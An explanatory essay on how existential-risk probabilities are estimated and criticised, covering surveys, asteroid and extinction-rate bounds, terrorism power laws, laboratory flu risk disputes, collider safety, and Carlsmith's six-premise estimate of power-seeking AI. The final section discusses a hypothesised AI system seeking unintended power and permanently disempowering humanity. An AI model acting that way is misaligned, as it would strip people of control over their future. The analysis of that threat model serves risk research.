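# Estimates of existential risk and the critique of invented probabilities

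## What an existential-risk estimate is and what critics object to

An existential-risk estimate is a number for the chance that humanity will go extinct, or permanently lose its prospects, within a stated period. Philosophers, astronomers and economists have published such numbers since at least the 1990s. The best known comes from the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, who put the chance at 1 in 6 for the coming century. Researchers and donors use these estimates to decide which dangers deserve attention first. Critics object that many of the numbers are guesses, and that writing them as percentages doesn't change that.

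### The event and the date

An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects, and existential risk is the chance of one. A war that killed half of humanity would not count if the survivors eventually rebuilt. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Existential Risk*, defined an existential risk as one that could bring intelligent life from Earth to an early end or permanently ruin most of what such life might otherwise become. Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which, as Aird explains in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* (2020), could mean extinction, a collapse with no recovery, or a dystopia with no way out. The two definitions are equivalent for most purposes.

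Comparing two estimates requires checking which event and period each one covers. *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) reported a median answer of 19% for human extinction before 2100. Ord's estimate of 1 in 6, about 17%, is for existential catastrophe, which also includes collapse and dystopia, over the century from 2020. Someone who believes in a 19% chance of extinction by 2100 must put the chance of existential catastrophe by 2120 at 19% or higher, and probably a good deal higher, because the event is broader and the period runs twenty years longer. The survey's median was therefore more pessimistic than Ord's estimate by more than two percentage points. The exact difference is unknown because the survey didn't ask about existential catastrophe.

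Seth Baum points out in the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe* (2020) that the probability depends on how severe an event must be before it counts. Differences in the periods that estimates cover are easier to adjust for, but the adjustment requires an assumption about how risk varies over time. A 30% risk over five centuries is about 7% per century (0.93⁵ ≈ 0.70) only if every century is equally dangerous, and Ord thinks the present period is unusually dangerous and can't last.

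### Frequencies, beliefs and expected values

Some probabilities are frequencies. On *#72*, an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast, Ord said that an asteroid 10 kilometres across has about a one in 1.5 million chance of hitting Earth in an average century (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020). Astronomers can check a figure like that against counts of asteroids and their orbits.

Ord's 1 in 6 is a subjective probability, or credence, which measures how strongly a person believes something. It isn't an observed frequency, since there is no collection of 600 comparable centuries of which about 100 ended in catastrophe. Being subjective doesn't make it arbitrary. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020) describes the approach, in which a person starts with a prior belief, updates it on evidence by Bayes' rule, and should give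 others the reasons. In most sciences a poor prior does little harm, because the data eventually outweigh it. Data on existential risk are scarce. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025) points out that extinction would take events that have either been very improbable historically or have no precedent, so the prior has much more influence on the estimate.

A forecaster who uses past events to estimate the probability of a future one needs a reference class, which is the set of past cases similar enough to the event to give its base rate. An insurer pricing a policy for a 40-year-old driver has data on millions of drivers, but the estimate still depends on whether the class is all drivers or only those with sports cars. For nuclear war, the class might be the years since 1945, crises between nuclear powers, or great-power rivalries over several centuries, and these give different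 base rates. For the invention of a machine more intelligent than any human, it's hard to name a class that sceptics and worriers would both accept.

The numbers matter because people put them into expected values. An expected value is the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, added up. Suppose a hazard has a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing all 8 billion people this century, and a programme would cut that chance by a tenth. The expected saving is

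$$8{,}000{,}000{,}000 \times \frac{1}{1{,}000} \times \frac{1}{10} = 800{,}000 \text{ lives.}$$

At a probability of 1 in 1,000, the expected saving is 800,000 lives, eight times as many as a rival programme that is certain to save 100,000. If the probability is instead 1 in 100,000, the expected saving falls to 8,000 lives, far fewer than the rival programme would save.

It is not unusual for estimates in this field to differ by a factor of 100. For engineered pandemics over the next hundred years, Aird's (2020) database lists 1 in 30 from Ord and 0.0002% from James Fodor, in a reply to Ord. These differ by a factor of more than 16,000, though Fodor's number is for extinction only, and Fodor warned against taking it very seriously. Some arguments also count everyone who might live in the future, which makes the stakes vastly larger.

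### Averaging people who disagree

With a spread like that, the choice of average can affect the result more than what the experts know. If one expert says 0.01% and another says 20%, the mean is about 10%, while the geometric mean, the square root of the two numbers multiplied together, is about 0.45%. The geometric mean is halfway between the two estimates on a scale of factors of ten, about 45 times above the low one and 45 times below the high one.

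The median is the middle answer, and with only two answers it equals the mean. If a third expert says 0.1%, the median becomes 0.1%, the geometric mean about 0.27%, and the mean 6.7%.

Expected-value reasoning uses the mean, and there is a decent argument for doing so. If each of the two experts has an even chance of being right, the probability of catastrophe is half of 0.01% plus half of 20%, which is the mean, and the expected loss is proportional to it. But the mean depends mostly on the highest estimates, however good the arguments for the low ones are. If the optimist's estimate were a hundred times lower, the mean would fall only from 10.005% to 10.00005%. If the pessimist's estimate were 10% instead of 20%, the mean would fall to 5.005%.

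Giving each expert an equal chance of being right treats their answers as rival theories, one of which is correct, and one can reject that premise. If the answers are instead noisy estimates of a single underlying figure, with errors that run to factors of ten, the geometric mean or the median is the more natural summary. Choosing between these views requires judgement and can't be done by formula.

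The gap appears in real data. According to Aird's database, the median estimate on the forecasting site Metaculus in July 2019 of the chance that no humans would be alive by the start of 2100 was 1%, while the mean was 8%. The spread can also be far wider than in the two-expert example. *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, by the blogger titotal, shows AI experts' estimates of the chance of extinction within five years ranging from 1 in 100 billion to 1 in 10.

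### The best-known figures

John Leslie, a philosopher at the University of Guelph, published an early estimate of existential risk in *The end is nigh* (Leslie, 1996). After considering nuclear war, engineered disease, ozone loss and other threats, he put the risk of extinction within five centuries at about 5%, which he called a "guesstimate". He then raised it to 40% because of the cosmologist Brandon Carter's doomsday argument. The argument starts from when we happen to be alive. On Leslie's figures, about one in ten of all the humans born so far are alive now, so if humanity ends soon, our place in its history is fairly ordinary. If humanity lasts much longer, perhaps only one human in 10,000 will have lived when we did. Evidence favours whichever hypothesis makes it less surprising, so our being alive now favours an early end.

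Leslie's article contains no calculation that leads from 5% to 40%. Applying Bayes' rule directly to those two proportions raises 5% to about 98%, so the 40% must include a large discount that the article doesn't explain. Leslie's book of the same year gave another number, a chance of survival "perhaps as high as 70 per cent". In his review of the book, *Apocalypse sooner or later* (Times Higher Education, 1996), the engineer Ronald Bracewell objected that after so much technical talk about risk assessment, Leslie had ended by reporting an inclination.

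The astronomer Martin Rees wrote in *Our Final Century* (2003) that the odds were "no better than 50-50" that our present civilisation would survive the century. Tickell quotes and doubts this estimate in *A darker future for our pale blue dot*. Rees told Vision, in *Our Fragile Future*, that he was not an expert in many of the relevant sciences and had tried to quote people who were. He also denied predicting the end of the world. A blurb from the bookseller QBD, *Will the Human Race Survive the Twenty-First Century?*, changed his estimate for civilisation into a 50/50 chance for "our species", which is a much stronger claim.

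The Stern Review, the British government's 2006 study of the economics of climate change, assumed a 0.1% chance of extinction per year, which compounds to 9.5% over a century. It needed a figure like this to set its discount rate, the rate at which economists mark down benefits that arrive later. Aird leaves the figure out of the database because the review never offered it as an estimate, but it has circulated anyway. *Current Estimates for Likelihood of X-Risk?*, a forum post, combined it with the 19% from the 2008 survey and other reports to get a working figure of "~10% or 5-19%", though its writer admitted not knowing where the 5% came from.

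The 19% figure comes from an informal questionnaire that Sandberg and Bostrom gave to participants at a conference on global catastrophic risk in Oxford in July 2008, asking for their best guesses. The median estimates of the chance of extinction from particular causes included 5% for superintelligent AI, 5% for molecular nanotechnology weapons, 4% for all wars together, 2% for an engineered pandemic and 0.05% for a natural one. Sandberg and Bostrom advised readers to treat the results with caution. They also left out blank answers, some of which may have meant zero, in which case the true medians would be lower.

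Ord's table in *The Precipice* (2020) is the most complete of these efforts. It gives 1 in 10 for AI that escapes human control, 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics, 1 in 30 for unforeseen dangers, and 1 in 1,000 each for nuclear war and climate change. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that these estimates were subjective, that he had tried to keep them separate from the book's scientific figures, and that the text would not compel a reader to share them. The AI figure is the product of two judgements, a 50% chance that someone builds a machine more intelligent than humanity this century and a 20% chance that humanity then loses control of its future. The total assumes that people will respond to the dangers. If they carry on as now, Ord guesses that the total risk is about 1 in 3.

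Ord warns that his estimates show only the right order of magnitude, and that each could easily be three times too high or too low. The total could therefore be anywhere from about 6% to 50%. Aird thought a factor of three was surprisingly confident for this subject. His reaction seems right for the AI and pandemic entries, but much less so for asteroids.

### What lies behind the published numbers

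Beard and colleagues found 67 quantified claims in the wider literature, covering 13 kinds of hazard and counting the collapse of civilisation as well as extinction. They sorted the methods into four families. Analytical approaches, such as the doomsday argument, use almost no evidence about particular dangers. Modelling approaches range from simple extrapolation of past events, through fault trees (diagrams of how smaller failures combine into a large one), to full climate or epidemic models. Subjective approaches take one person's opinion or average many. Structured approaches are meant to improve on opinion by training people, weighting their answers, letting them revise after discussion, or having them trade in a prediction market.

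The team also graded each method informally. These are some of the grades:

| Method | Rigour | Handling of uncertainty | Ease of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analytical arguments | Very low | Very low | High |
| Extrapolation and simple models | Low | Low | High |
| Fault trees | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Adapted large-scale models | High | High | Very low |
| One person's opinion | Low to medium | Very low | High |
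| Opinion surveys | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Structured elicitation | Medium to high | Medium | Low |

Baum noticed that the better methods are harder to use. This partly explains why 45% of the 66 sources that Beard and colleagues reviewed relied at least partly on somebody's opinion, with no direct reference to a model, data or an analytical argument. That group included every source on AI, which many in the field rank as the greatest danger. Beard and colleagues classed the estimates from Rees and the Stern Review as opinions without clear reasoning.

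The count has limits because it predates the large forecasting exercises of the 2020s and because expert opinion is a respectable tool in other sciences where data are scarce. Using a model doesn't guarantee agreement either. Beard and colleagues describe two estimates of the risk from laboratory work on influenza that used the same simple model but differed by more than seven orders of magnitude. Their sharpest complaint is that researchers keep repeating badly made estimates when better ones exist.

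### Three objections

The most basic objection is that many of the numbers lack an adequate basis. Some estimators partly agree. The AI researcher Paul Christiano, whose 10% for the value at stake from misaligned AI appears in Aird's database, said of it, "I made up 10%, it’s kind of a random number." In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in AI as Normal Technology, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should not use such forecasts as a guide. The objection is weak against the asteroid figure and strong against the AI figures, so it has to be argued separately for each hazard.

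Critics also object to false precision, or stating a number more exactly than the evidence allows. Even an estimate with a real basis can have this fault. The 2008 survey's median for extinction through nuclear terrorism was 0.03%, and it's hard to imagine what evidence could have justified choosing 0.03% over 0.3%. Beard and colleagues found that experts tended to hedge precise figures with vague language instead of giving a range.

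The last objection is that the people who make the estimates may be biased. Ord's figures appear in a book arguing that protecting humanity's future is the central challenge of our time, and the 19% came from people who had chosen to attend a conference on catastrophe. Beard and colleagues warn that averaging opinions doesn't remove a bias that the whole group shares, and that the choice of experts can determine the result in advance. Aird adds that the estimates in the database are probably not very independent, since many of the estimators knew each other and had seen each other's numbers. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. But a person who honestly concludes that a danger is large has good reason to work on it, so their estimate and priorities could match without any bias.

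## Estimates from past events and physical models

For a few hazards, researchers can estimate the risk from records of past events and physics, with little need for opinion. This works well for asteroids, fairly well for natural hazards taken together, and much less well for events far larger than any on record.

### Asteroids

An estimate of asteroid risk combines the frequency of impacts of each size with a damage threshold, the size at which an impact would cause a global catastrophe. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor treat asteroid risk as an exception among existential risks because it concerns a purely physical system. Nobody has observed a very large impact, but astronomers have observed thousands of small ones and can extend the relation between an impact's energy and its frequency to larger sizes. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie,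 Ord and Bonsall, 2019) gives resulting frequencies of about once in 500,000 years for asteroids at least 1 kilometre across and about once in 6 million years for those at least 5 kilometres across.

One impact in 500,000 years is a 1 in 5,000 chance per century. Astronomers can make a better estimate for the coming century by tracking the asteroids themselves. They have now plotted the paths of 95% of the asteroids more than 1 kilometre wide, as ÓhÉigeartaigh reports, and Ord puts the chance that one hits Earth in the next hundred years at 1 in 120,000. If only the untracked 5% could hit Earth, the 1 in 5,000 chance would fall to 1 in 100,000, which is close to Ord's estimate.

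The damage threshold is much less certain. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite an estimate that impacts large enough to disrupt photosynthesis severely happen once in about 15 million years, 30 times less often than 1-kilometre impacts. Baum would set the threshold for a possible global catastrophe at only 100 metres, while other researchers think some people would survive even a 10-kilometre asteroid like the one that struck 66 million years ago. titotal adds that we have no data on whether humanity would manage to deflect an asteroid in time. Despite these uncertainties, the frequency of impacts sets an upper limit on the risk of extinction from them. If asteroids under 1 kilometre can't kill everyone, that risk is below 1 in 120,000 this century.

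The extinction risk from volcanoes is harder to estimate. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues list two published estimates of how often eruptions eject more than 1,000 cubic kilometres of material: once every 1.1 million years and once every 17,000 years. These differ by a factor of about 65, and volcanologists doubt that a single eruption could cause human extinction.

### The bound from humanity's survival

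Adding up the known hazards would leave out the unknown ones. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues get round this by asking what extinction rates are compatible with our still being here. If the yearly rate of extinction from natural causes is a constant μ, then

$$P(\text{surviving } t \text{ years}) = e^{-\mu t}.$$

Fossils show that *Homo sapiens* has lasted at least 200,000 years. At an extinction rate of about 1 in 14,000 per year, a species would have a one in a million chance of lasting that long, so the team treats higher rates as almost certainly wrong. At 1 in 87,000 per year the chance is one in ten, so the true rate is probably lower than that, but this conclusion is much less certain. The genus *Homo* goes back about 2 million years, and the rate that would give it a one in ten chance of lasting that long is 1 in 870,000 per year.

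Over a century, these upper bounds come to about 0.7%, 0.1% and 0.01%, and the actual risk could be far below all of them. The last one deserves the least weight because a genus can survive while species within it die out, as every species of *Homo* except ours has.

The obvious objection to estimates from past events is survivorship bias. Nobody can observe their own species' extinction, so a clean record might reflect luck instead of safety. Writers on existential risk call the resulting gap in the record the anthropic shadow. Suppose huge impacts strike 500 of 1,000 planets where life is developing, and observers later evolve on all 500 planets that were missed but on only 5 of those that were hit. Only about 1% of the 505 planets with observers have such an impact in their past, so observers who took the record at face value would think the hazard about 50 times rarer than it is. *Evolutionary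 Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) uses a toy model of this kind to argue that we tend to underestimate catastrophic risk.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested how much this could distort their bounds. They assumed that after *Homo sapiens* appeared, some further step, such as language or science, had to happen before anyone could study the record, and they modelled its timing in four ways. When the step happens by chance at a constant rate, the strictest bound changes by a factor of about 1.2 at most, and the looser one by less than 2. The effect is small because, if extinction usually came quickly, the few species that became observers would mostly have done so quickly too. With a typical extinction time of 1,000 years, observers would look back on about 1,000 years of history, far less than the 200,000 years we look back on.

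The bound fails if observers need a fixed time to develop, say 200,000 years, and can't arrive sooner. Every observer would then see a record at least that long, however dangerous the world was. The team finds this implausible, noting that some African communities were making art and advanced tools more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia. At an extinction rate of 1 in 10,000 per year, a species would have about a 1 in 485 million chance of lasting 200,000 years (e⁻²⁰; the paper gives 1 in 200 million). Anyone who explains our survival by a chance that small can hardly rule out observers developing early, which would be less improbable.

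This answer to the survivorship objection is convincing, but it doesn't address the other assumption, that the risks have not increased. Baum, whom ÓhÉigeartaigh cites, warns that old hazards may now interact with the fragility of modern civilisation. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues give two examples: a government could mistake a small asteroid impact for a nuclear attack, and air travel could spread a disease that would once have stayed local.

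The long record gives no bound on the risk from weapons and new technologies. The team still concludes that human-made risks are probably greater than natural ones, and mainly illustrates this with President Kennedy's remark that the odds of nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis were between one in three and even. If 0.1% of nuclear wars caused extinction, the risk that year would have been more than four times the most conservative bound on natural risk. The conclusion may well be right, but the 0.1% is an assumption and Kennedy's odds were a guess.

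### Extending a curve to extinction

Where no extinction-sized event has happened, researchers sometimes extrapolate from smaller ones. Terrorism offers unusually good data for this. *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events* (Clauset and Woodard, 2012) analysed 13,274 deadly attacks from 1968 to 2007. Among attacks that killed at least 10 people, the death tolls fitted a power law, a curve on which every tenfold increase in size makes an event rarer by the same factor. The fitted exponent of 2.4 means that the chance of at least *x* deaths is proportional to *x* to the power −1.4. Attacks that kill 1,000 or more people are therefore about 25 times rarer than attacks that kill 100 or more.

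Clauset and Woodard tested whether the attacks of 11 September 2001 were a statistical outlier. They removed the New York attack, which killed 2,749 people by their count, and fitted curves to the rest of the data. The power law gave a 30% to 35% chance of at least one attack of that size in the period. The stretched exponential and the log-normal, which fitted the data about equally well, gave 19% and 11%. The largest remaining attack had killed about 500 people, so the curves were extrapolated by a factor of between five and six. Even so, their estimates differed by a factor of only about three. In their *Rejoinder* to comments on the paper, Clauset and Woodard (2014) argued that the regularity of the pattern suggests that smaller attacks can be used to help estimate the odds of large ones. This argument is reasonable for an extrapolation of this size.

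Extinction is much further away. titotal extended the line to the whole human population and got a probability of 3 in a billion over 50 years, with the advice not to take the number very seriously. Clauset and Woodard's figures give roughly the same answer. In their fit, each deadly attack has a 0.0027% chance of killing at least 2,749 people. Killing 8 billion takes 2.9 million times as many deaths, which the power law makes about 1.1 billion times less likely. At the 2007 level of about 2,000 deadly attacks a year, 50 years would bring 100,000 attacks, so the expected number of extinctions is

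$$100{,}000 \times 0.000027 \times \frac{1}{1.1 \text{ billion}} \approx 2.5 \text{ in a billion.}$$

Using the average attack rate for 1968 to 2007 instead lowers the estimate to about 0.4 in a billion, but the estimate's other problems are more serious.

A slight bend in the line matters far more. If the slope got steeper by 0.15 with every tenfold increase beyond the New York death toll, attacks ten times as deadly would be only about 16% rarer than a straight line predicts, a difference nobody could detect in a handful of events. But extinction is six and a half tenfold steps away, and there the probability would be more than 1,000 times lower. titotal makes the same point about a very slight downward curve. Clauset and Woodard did find slight curvature in their data, and the log-normal and stretched exponential curves both eventually fall faster than any power law.

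According to titotal, the slope also changed over the years, with an exponent that ranged from 1.5 to 3. If we hold the chance of another New York-sized attack fixed, going from one end of that range to the other changes the extinction estimate by a factor of about five billion. The estimate also assumes that future attacks come from the same process as past ones. Clauset and Woodard say it would be foolish to believe this in a strong sense over very long periods. A new weapon could make the estimate far too low, and a bend could make it far too high.

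### The laboratory flu dispute

Another approach breaks an unprecedented event into steps that have happened, or nearly happened, before. The two influenza estimates that Beard and colleagues found to be more than seven orders of magnitude apart both used this method. They estimated the risk from experiments that made H5N1 bird flu transmissible through the air between ferrets. The model multiplies the chance that a laboratory worker gets infected by the chance that the infection then spreads through the population.

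Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, argued that the experiments were too dangerous. For the first step they used American records from 2004 to 2010, which show four infections in 2,044 laboratory-years of work at biosafety level 3 (the second-highest level of containment), or about 2 per 1,000 laboratory-years. For the second step they used a range of 5% to 60%.

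In *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* (2015), Ron Fouchier, a virologist who does this research at Erasmus MC in Rotterdam, changed both inputs. None of the recorded infections involved a virus, so he started from less than one infection per 70,000 person-years. He divided this by 10 for his laboratory's sealed cabinets, training and other precautions, then multiplied by 0.35 because the staff had been vaccinated and by 0.2 because they would take antiviral drugs after an exposure. With ten workers, this gives one infection per million years. He then cut the chance of spread by a factor of 100 because treated workers would shed less virus, by another 100 because they would be quarantined, and by 2 because the virus had adapted to ferrets.

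| Input | Lipsitch and Inglesby | Fouchier | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infections per laboratory-year | 2 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million | 2,000 |
| Chance that an infection spreads | 5% to 60% | 0.00025% to 0.003% | 20,000 |
| Chance of both, per laboratory-year | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 800 | 1 in 400 billion to 1 in 33 billion | 40 million |

Fouchier concluded that his laboratory would start an outbreak less than once in 33 billion years, and called the risk negligible.

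Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015), in their *Reply*, disputed the starting point of Fouchier's calculation. When something hasn't happened in *n* laboratory-years, the data are compatible with any rate from zero to about 3/*n*. Here the upper limit is 3 in 2,044, or 1.5 per 1,000, nearly the figure Fouchier had set out to replace. They added that workers had caught infections in high-containment laboratories in China, Singapore, Britain, Russia and Taiwan, and that laboratories around the world often fail to report infections. Klotz (2015), in *Comments on Fouchier's calculation of risk and elapsed time for escape*, compared the 5% to 60% range for spread with two other published ranges, 5% to 15% and 1% to 30%, and found them consistent. In his *Reply* to those comments (2015), Fouchier objected that Klotz had given no scientific basis for adjusting the numbers to a laboratory's actual precautions,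 which he considered the key challenge.

Fouchier has a point, since a laboratory with sealed cabinets and vaccinated staff is presumably safer than average. But he admitted that no exact figure exists for how well individual precautions work, and his factor of 10 was an assumption. Multiplying the factors, as he did, is also valid only if each precaution keeps working when the others fail. Drugs and quarantine both depend on somebody noticing the exposure. If one infection in ten went unnoticed, quarantine would cut the spread by a factor of about 9 instead of 100.

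### Three models of biological extinction

*Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (Millett and Snyder-Beattie, 2017) uses three methods to estimate the probability of extinction from biological weapons and accidents for a cost-effectiveness calculation. It reports all the results, showing how much the estimates vary.

For their first method, Millett and Snyder-Beattie used the answers from the 2008 Oxford conference survey. For the second, they started with a consultancy's estimate that accidents in American research on potential pandemic pathogens have a 0.002% to 0.1% chance per year of starting a pandemic. They doubled this to allow for deliberate misuse, multiplied it by four to cover the rest of the world, and assumed that 1 in 10,000 such pandemics would lead to an existential catastrophe, a figure they call "somewhat arbitrary". For the third, they extended power laws for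 terrorism and war to events that kill more than 5 billion people, and assumed that 10% of those events would end in extinction.

| Method | Probability per century |
|---|---|
| 2008 survey | 0.05% to 2% |
| Pathogen research | 0.00016% to 0.008% |
| Power laws | 0.005% to 0.014% |

The highest figure is 12,500 times the lowest, and most of that gap comes from the survey. The two calculated ranges are closer together, but that isn't strong evidence for either, because each includes a made-up factor that could easily have been ten or a hundred times larger or smaller.

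Over 50 years, Millett and Snyder-Beattie's terrorism estimate comes to 7 in 100,000, more than 20,000 times titotal's 3 in a billion, although both are based on power laws for terrorism. They differ largely because the power laws have different slopes. Millett and Snyder-Beattie used a slope for chemical and biological attacks that makes a tenfold larger attack only about three times rarer, while Clauset and Woodard's fit makes it 25 times rarer.

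Millett and Snyder-Beattie say that their estimates could be wrong by many orders of magnitude. They also regard the models as conservative, because historical data can't reflect the main future danger, which is technology that lets many more people build advanced weapons. They think uncertainty about a very small probability is a reason to worry more.

### Model error and particle colliders

The argument for that view comes from Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*. A risk report gives the probability of a catastrophe on the assumption that the report's own argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the probability we actually want is

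$$P(X) = P(A)\,P(X \mid A) + P(\text{not } A)\,P(X \mid \text{not } A).$$

Suppose a report calculates a risk of one in a billion. The argument looks solid, and we think there is a one in a thousand chance that it contains a serious flaw. If it does, we still think the catastrophe unlikely, and again say one in a thousand. Then

$$P(X) = 0.999 \times 10^{-9} + 10^{-3} \times 10^{-3} \approx 10^{-6}.$$

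The risk is about one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. Nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the report is wrong, so making the calculation more precise would barely change the estimate.

A one in a thousand chance of a serious flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers would be retracted if all papers received as much scrutiny as those in leading journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Errors can also lie in the model or the underlying theory. In 1954 American physicists expected the Castle Bravo nuclear test to yield 4 to 8 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had left out a reaction involving lithium-7. Before anyone knew that radioactivity helped to heat the Earth, Lord Kelvin calculated that the planet was 20 to 40 million years old.

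Ord and colleagues applied the formula to particle colliders. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened at Brookhaven, New York, some people worried that it might create a strangelet, a hypothetical clump of matter that could convert the Earth into more of itself. Physicists replied that cosmic rays have caused similar collisions for billions of years without destroying the Moon. The Moon's survival is good evidence against a large risk, but weaker evidence against a small one. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* points out that, on the most conservative calculations in one safety analysis, a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe at the collider was compatible with a 37% chance that the Moon would have survived.

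Another analysis put the strangelet risk below 2 in a billion per year of operation. Ord and colleagues counted about 30 steps in its argument. With a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the calculated risk.

Survivorship bias also left a gap in the collider's safety argument. Five years after the collider began running, the physicist Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noted in *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* that the Earth's survival can't by itself show that such disasters are rare, since observers only find themselves on surviving planets. They proposed a corrected bound of one in a trillion per year, but *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom* replied that their analysis contained "a fundamental error which invalidates their conclusions".

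The main safety study of black holes at the Large Hadron Collider, near Geneva, took a better approach. It made three arguments, so an error in one wouldn't necessarily undermine the others. The first was that any black holes would quickly evaporate. The second was that if they didn't, they would have to shed their electric charge rapidly for those made by a collider to be dangerous while those made by cosmic rays were harmless, and current physics suggests they couldn't. The third was that even if both of those arguments failed, the survival of dense stars ruled out a kind that could consume the Earth quickly. The study gave no probability, but according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), its co-author Michelangelo Mangano spoke at an Oxford conference of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. Such a figure may be fine as a result within the theory, but as an overall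 probability it would require more confidence in the theory than any physicist could justify.

For most estimates, a mistake is as likely to make a report's figure too high as too low. But a figure of one in a billion can be too high by at most one in a billion, while the true risk could be many times greater. Another objection is that this reasoning would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues answer that without a plausible mechanism, *not* dropping the pencil is just as likely to destroy it, so the two possibilities cancel. That seems right for pencils, though someone still has to decide which mechanisms are plausible.

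The more serious difficulty is estimating P(X | not A), the chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed. Ord and colleagues concede that we have very little idea what it is for the Large Hadron Collider. The worked example used one in a thousand. If we choose one in a million instead, the total falls to about 2 in a billion, and if we choose one in ten, it rises to 1 in 10,000. Collision data and star counts cannot settle the choice, because it concerns what happens if our understanding of that evidence is wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor argue more generally that a forecasting model cannot be used to estimate the probability that it is mistaken, or the risk if it is. The formula gives a good reason to distrust a calculated one in a billion, but the number that replaces it is a subjective probability.

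## Estimates from chains of argued steps

No past events resemble a loss of control to machines, and no physical model predicts one. People who want a probability for it usually split the catastrophe into steps, give each step a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones have happened, and multiply. For three steps,

$$P(A \text{ and } B \text{ and } C) = P(A)\,P(B \mid A)\,P(C \mid A \text{ and } B).$$

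This rule is a theorem, so the disputes are about the numbers people put into it. Suppose Saturday and Sunday each have a 50% chance of rain. If wet weather tends to last, the chance of rain on Sunday after a wet Saturday might be 80%, so the chance of rain on both days would be 50% × 80%, or 40%. Multiplying 50% by 50% would wrongly give 25%, because it treats the two days as independent.

### Carlsmith's six premises

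Ord's figure for AI multiplies two judgements. The best-known longer chain comes from Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report for Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker he worked for. It concerns AI systems that seek power nobody meant them to have, because power is useful for almost any goal. Carlsmith argued that the following could all happen by 2070, and gave each premise a probability conditional on the ones before it:

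1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that beat the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science or strategy, and that make plans and understand what power would let them do (65%).
2. There are strong incentives to build them (80%).
3. It is much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive enough to deploy (40%).
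4. Some deployed systems do seek power in this way and cause more than $1 trillion of damage (65%).
5. The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power (40%).
6. This loss is an existential catastrophe (95%).

The product is about 5%. Carlsmith gave premise 3 only 40%, partly because he thought training might remove much of the tendency to seek power and testing would expose many of the remaining problems before deployment. On premise 5, he noted that a trillion dollars in damage is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, and far less severe than the end of human control.

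Carlsmith called his estimates unstable. When he assigned low and high values to every premise, the overall probability ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending partly on his mood. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%, without publishing new figures for the six premises.

### Where the reviewers disagreed

Open Philanthropy invited reviews of the report, and twelve reviewers let it publish their probabilities. The lowest overall probability was 0.00002%, from the philosopher David Thorstad. The highest was more than 77%, from Nate Soares, in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. The median was between 2% and 3.5%, and the mean was about 17%.

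The forecasting company Good Judgment later put the same questions to 21 superforecasters, people with top records on short-range forecasting questions. Their median total in May 2023 was 1%. The table compares their answers with Carlsmith's and with those of three reviewers: Thorstad, the philosopher David Wallace and the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo. The last two rows come from simple multiplication.

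| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters | Wallace | Thorstad | Kokotajlo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Capability | 65% | 80% | 10% | 75% | 77% |
| 2. Incentives | 80% | 90% | 80% | 20% | 90% |
| 3. Hard to make safe | 40% | 58% | 30% | 0.1% | 75% |
| 4. Major damage | 65% | 25% | 95% | 30% | 90% |
| 5. Humanity loses power | 40% | 5% | 75% | 0.5% | 95% |
| 6. Catastrophe | 95% | 40% | no answer | 98% | 98% |
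| Stated total | 5% | 1% | 2% | 0.00002% | 65% |
| Product of the premises | 5% | 0.2% | 1.7% | 0.00002% | 44% |
| Product if 1 and 2 are certain | 9.9% | 0.3% | 21% | 0.00015% | 63% |

The best argument for the method is that it shows where people disagree. Thorstad's total is about 230,000 times lower than Carlsmith's, and premises 3 and 5 alone account for a factor of 32,000. Thorstad wanted a better argument that AI systems would seek power at all, and he doubted that humanity's loss of power would be permanent. The superforecasters thought the first three premises more likely than Carlsmith did, and the last three much less likely. Carlsmith said he had not moved far towards their total, partly because premise 6 is largely a question of ethics, on which he saw less reason to defer to forecasters.

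### What has happened since

Events up to late 2026 have largely settled premises 1 and 2. AI agents prove long-open mathematical conjectures and complete software projects that would take skilled people days or longer, and companies spend heavily to build and sell them. Strategic awareness is harder to verify than skill at mathematics, but it no longer looks like the obstacle. Treating both premises as certain and keeping Carlsmith's other original probabilities raises his estimate from 5% to 9.9%.

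The change is much larger for reviewers who were sceptical mainly about the technology. Wallace gave premise 1 a probability of only 10%. If that premise is assumed to be true, his other answers imply a 21% chance that humanity loses power, about twice Carlsmith's figure. Thorstad's total hardly changes in absolute terms, because his doubts were about what such systems would do.

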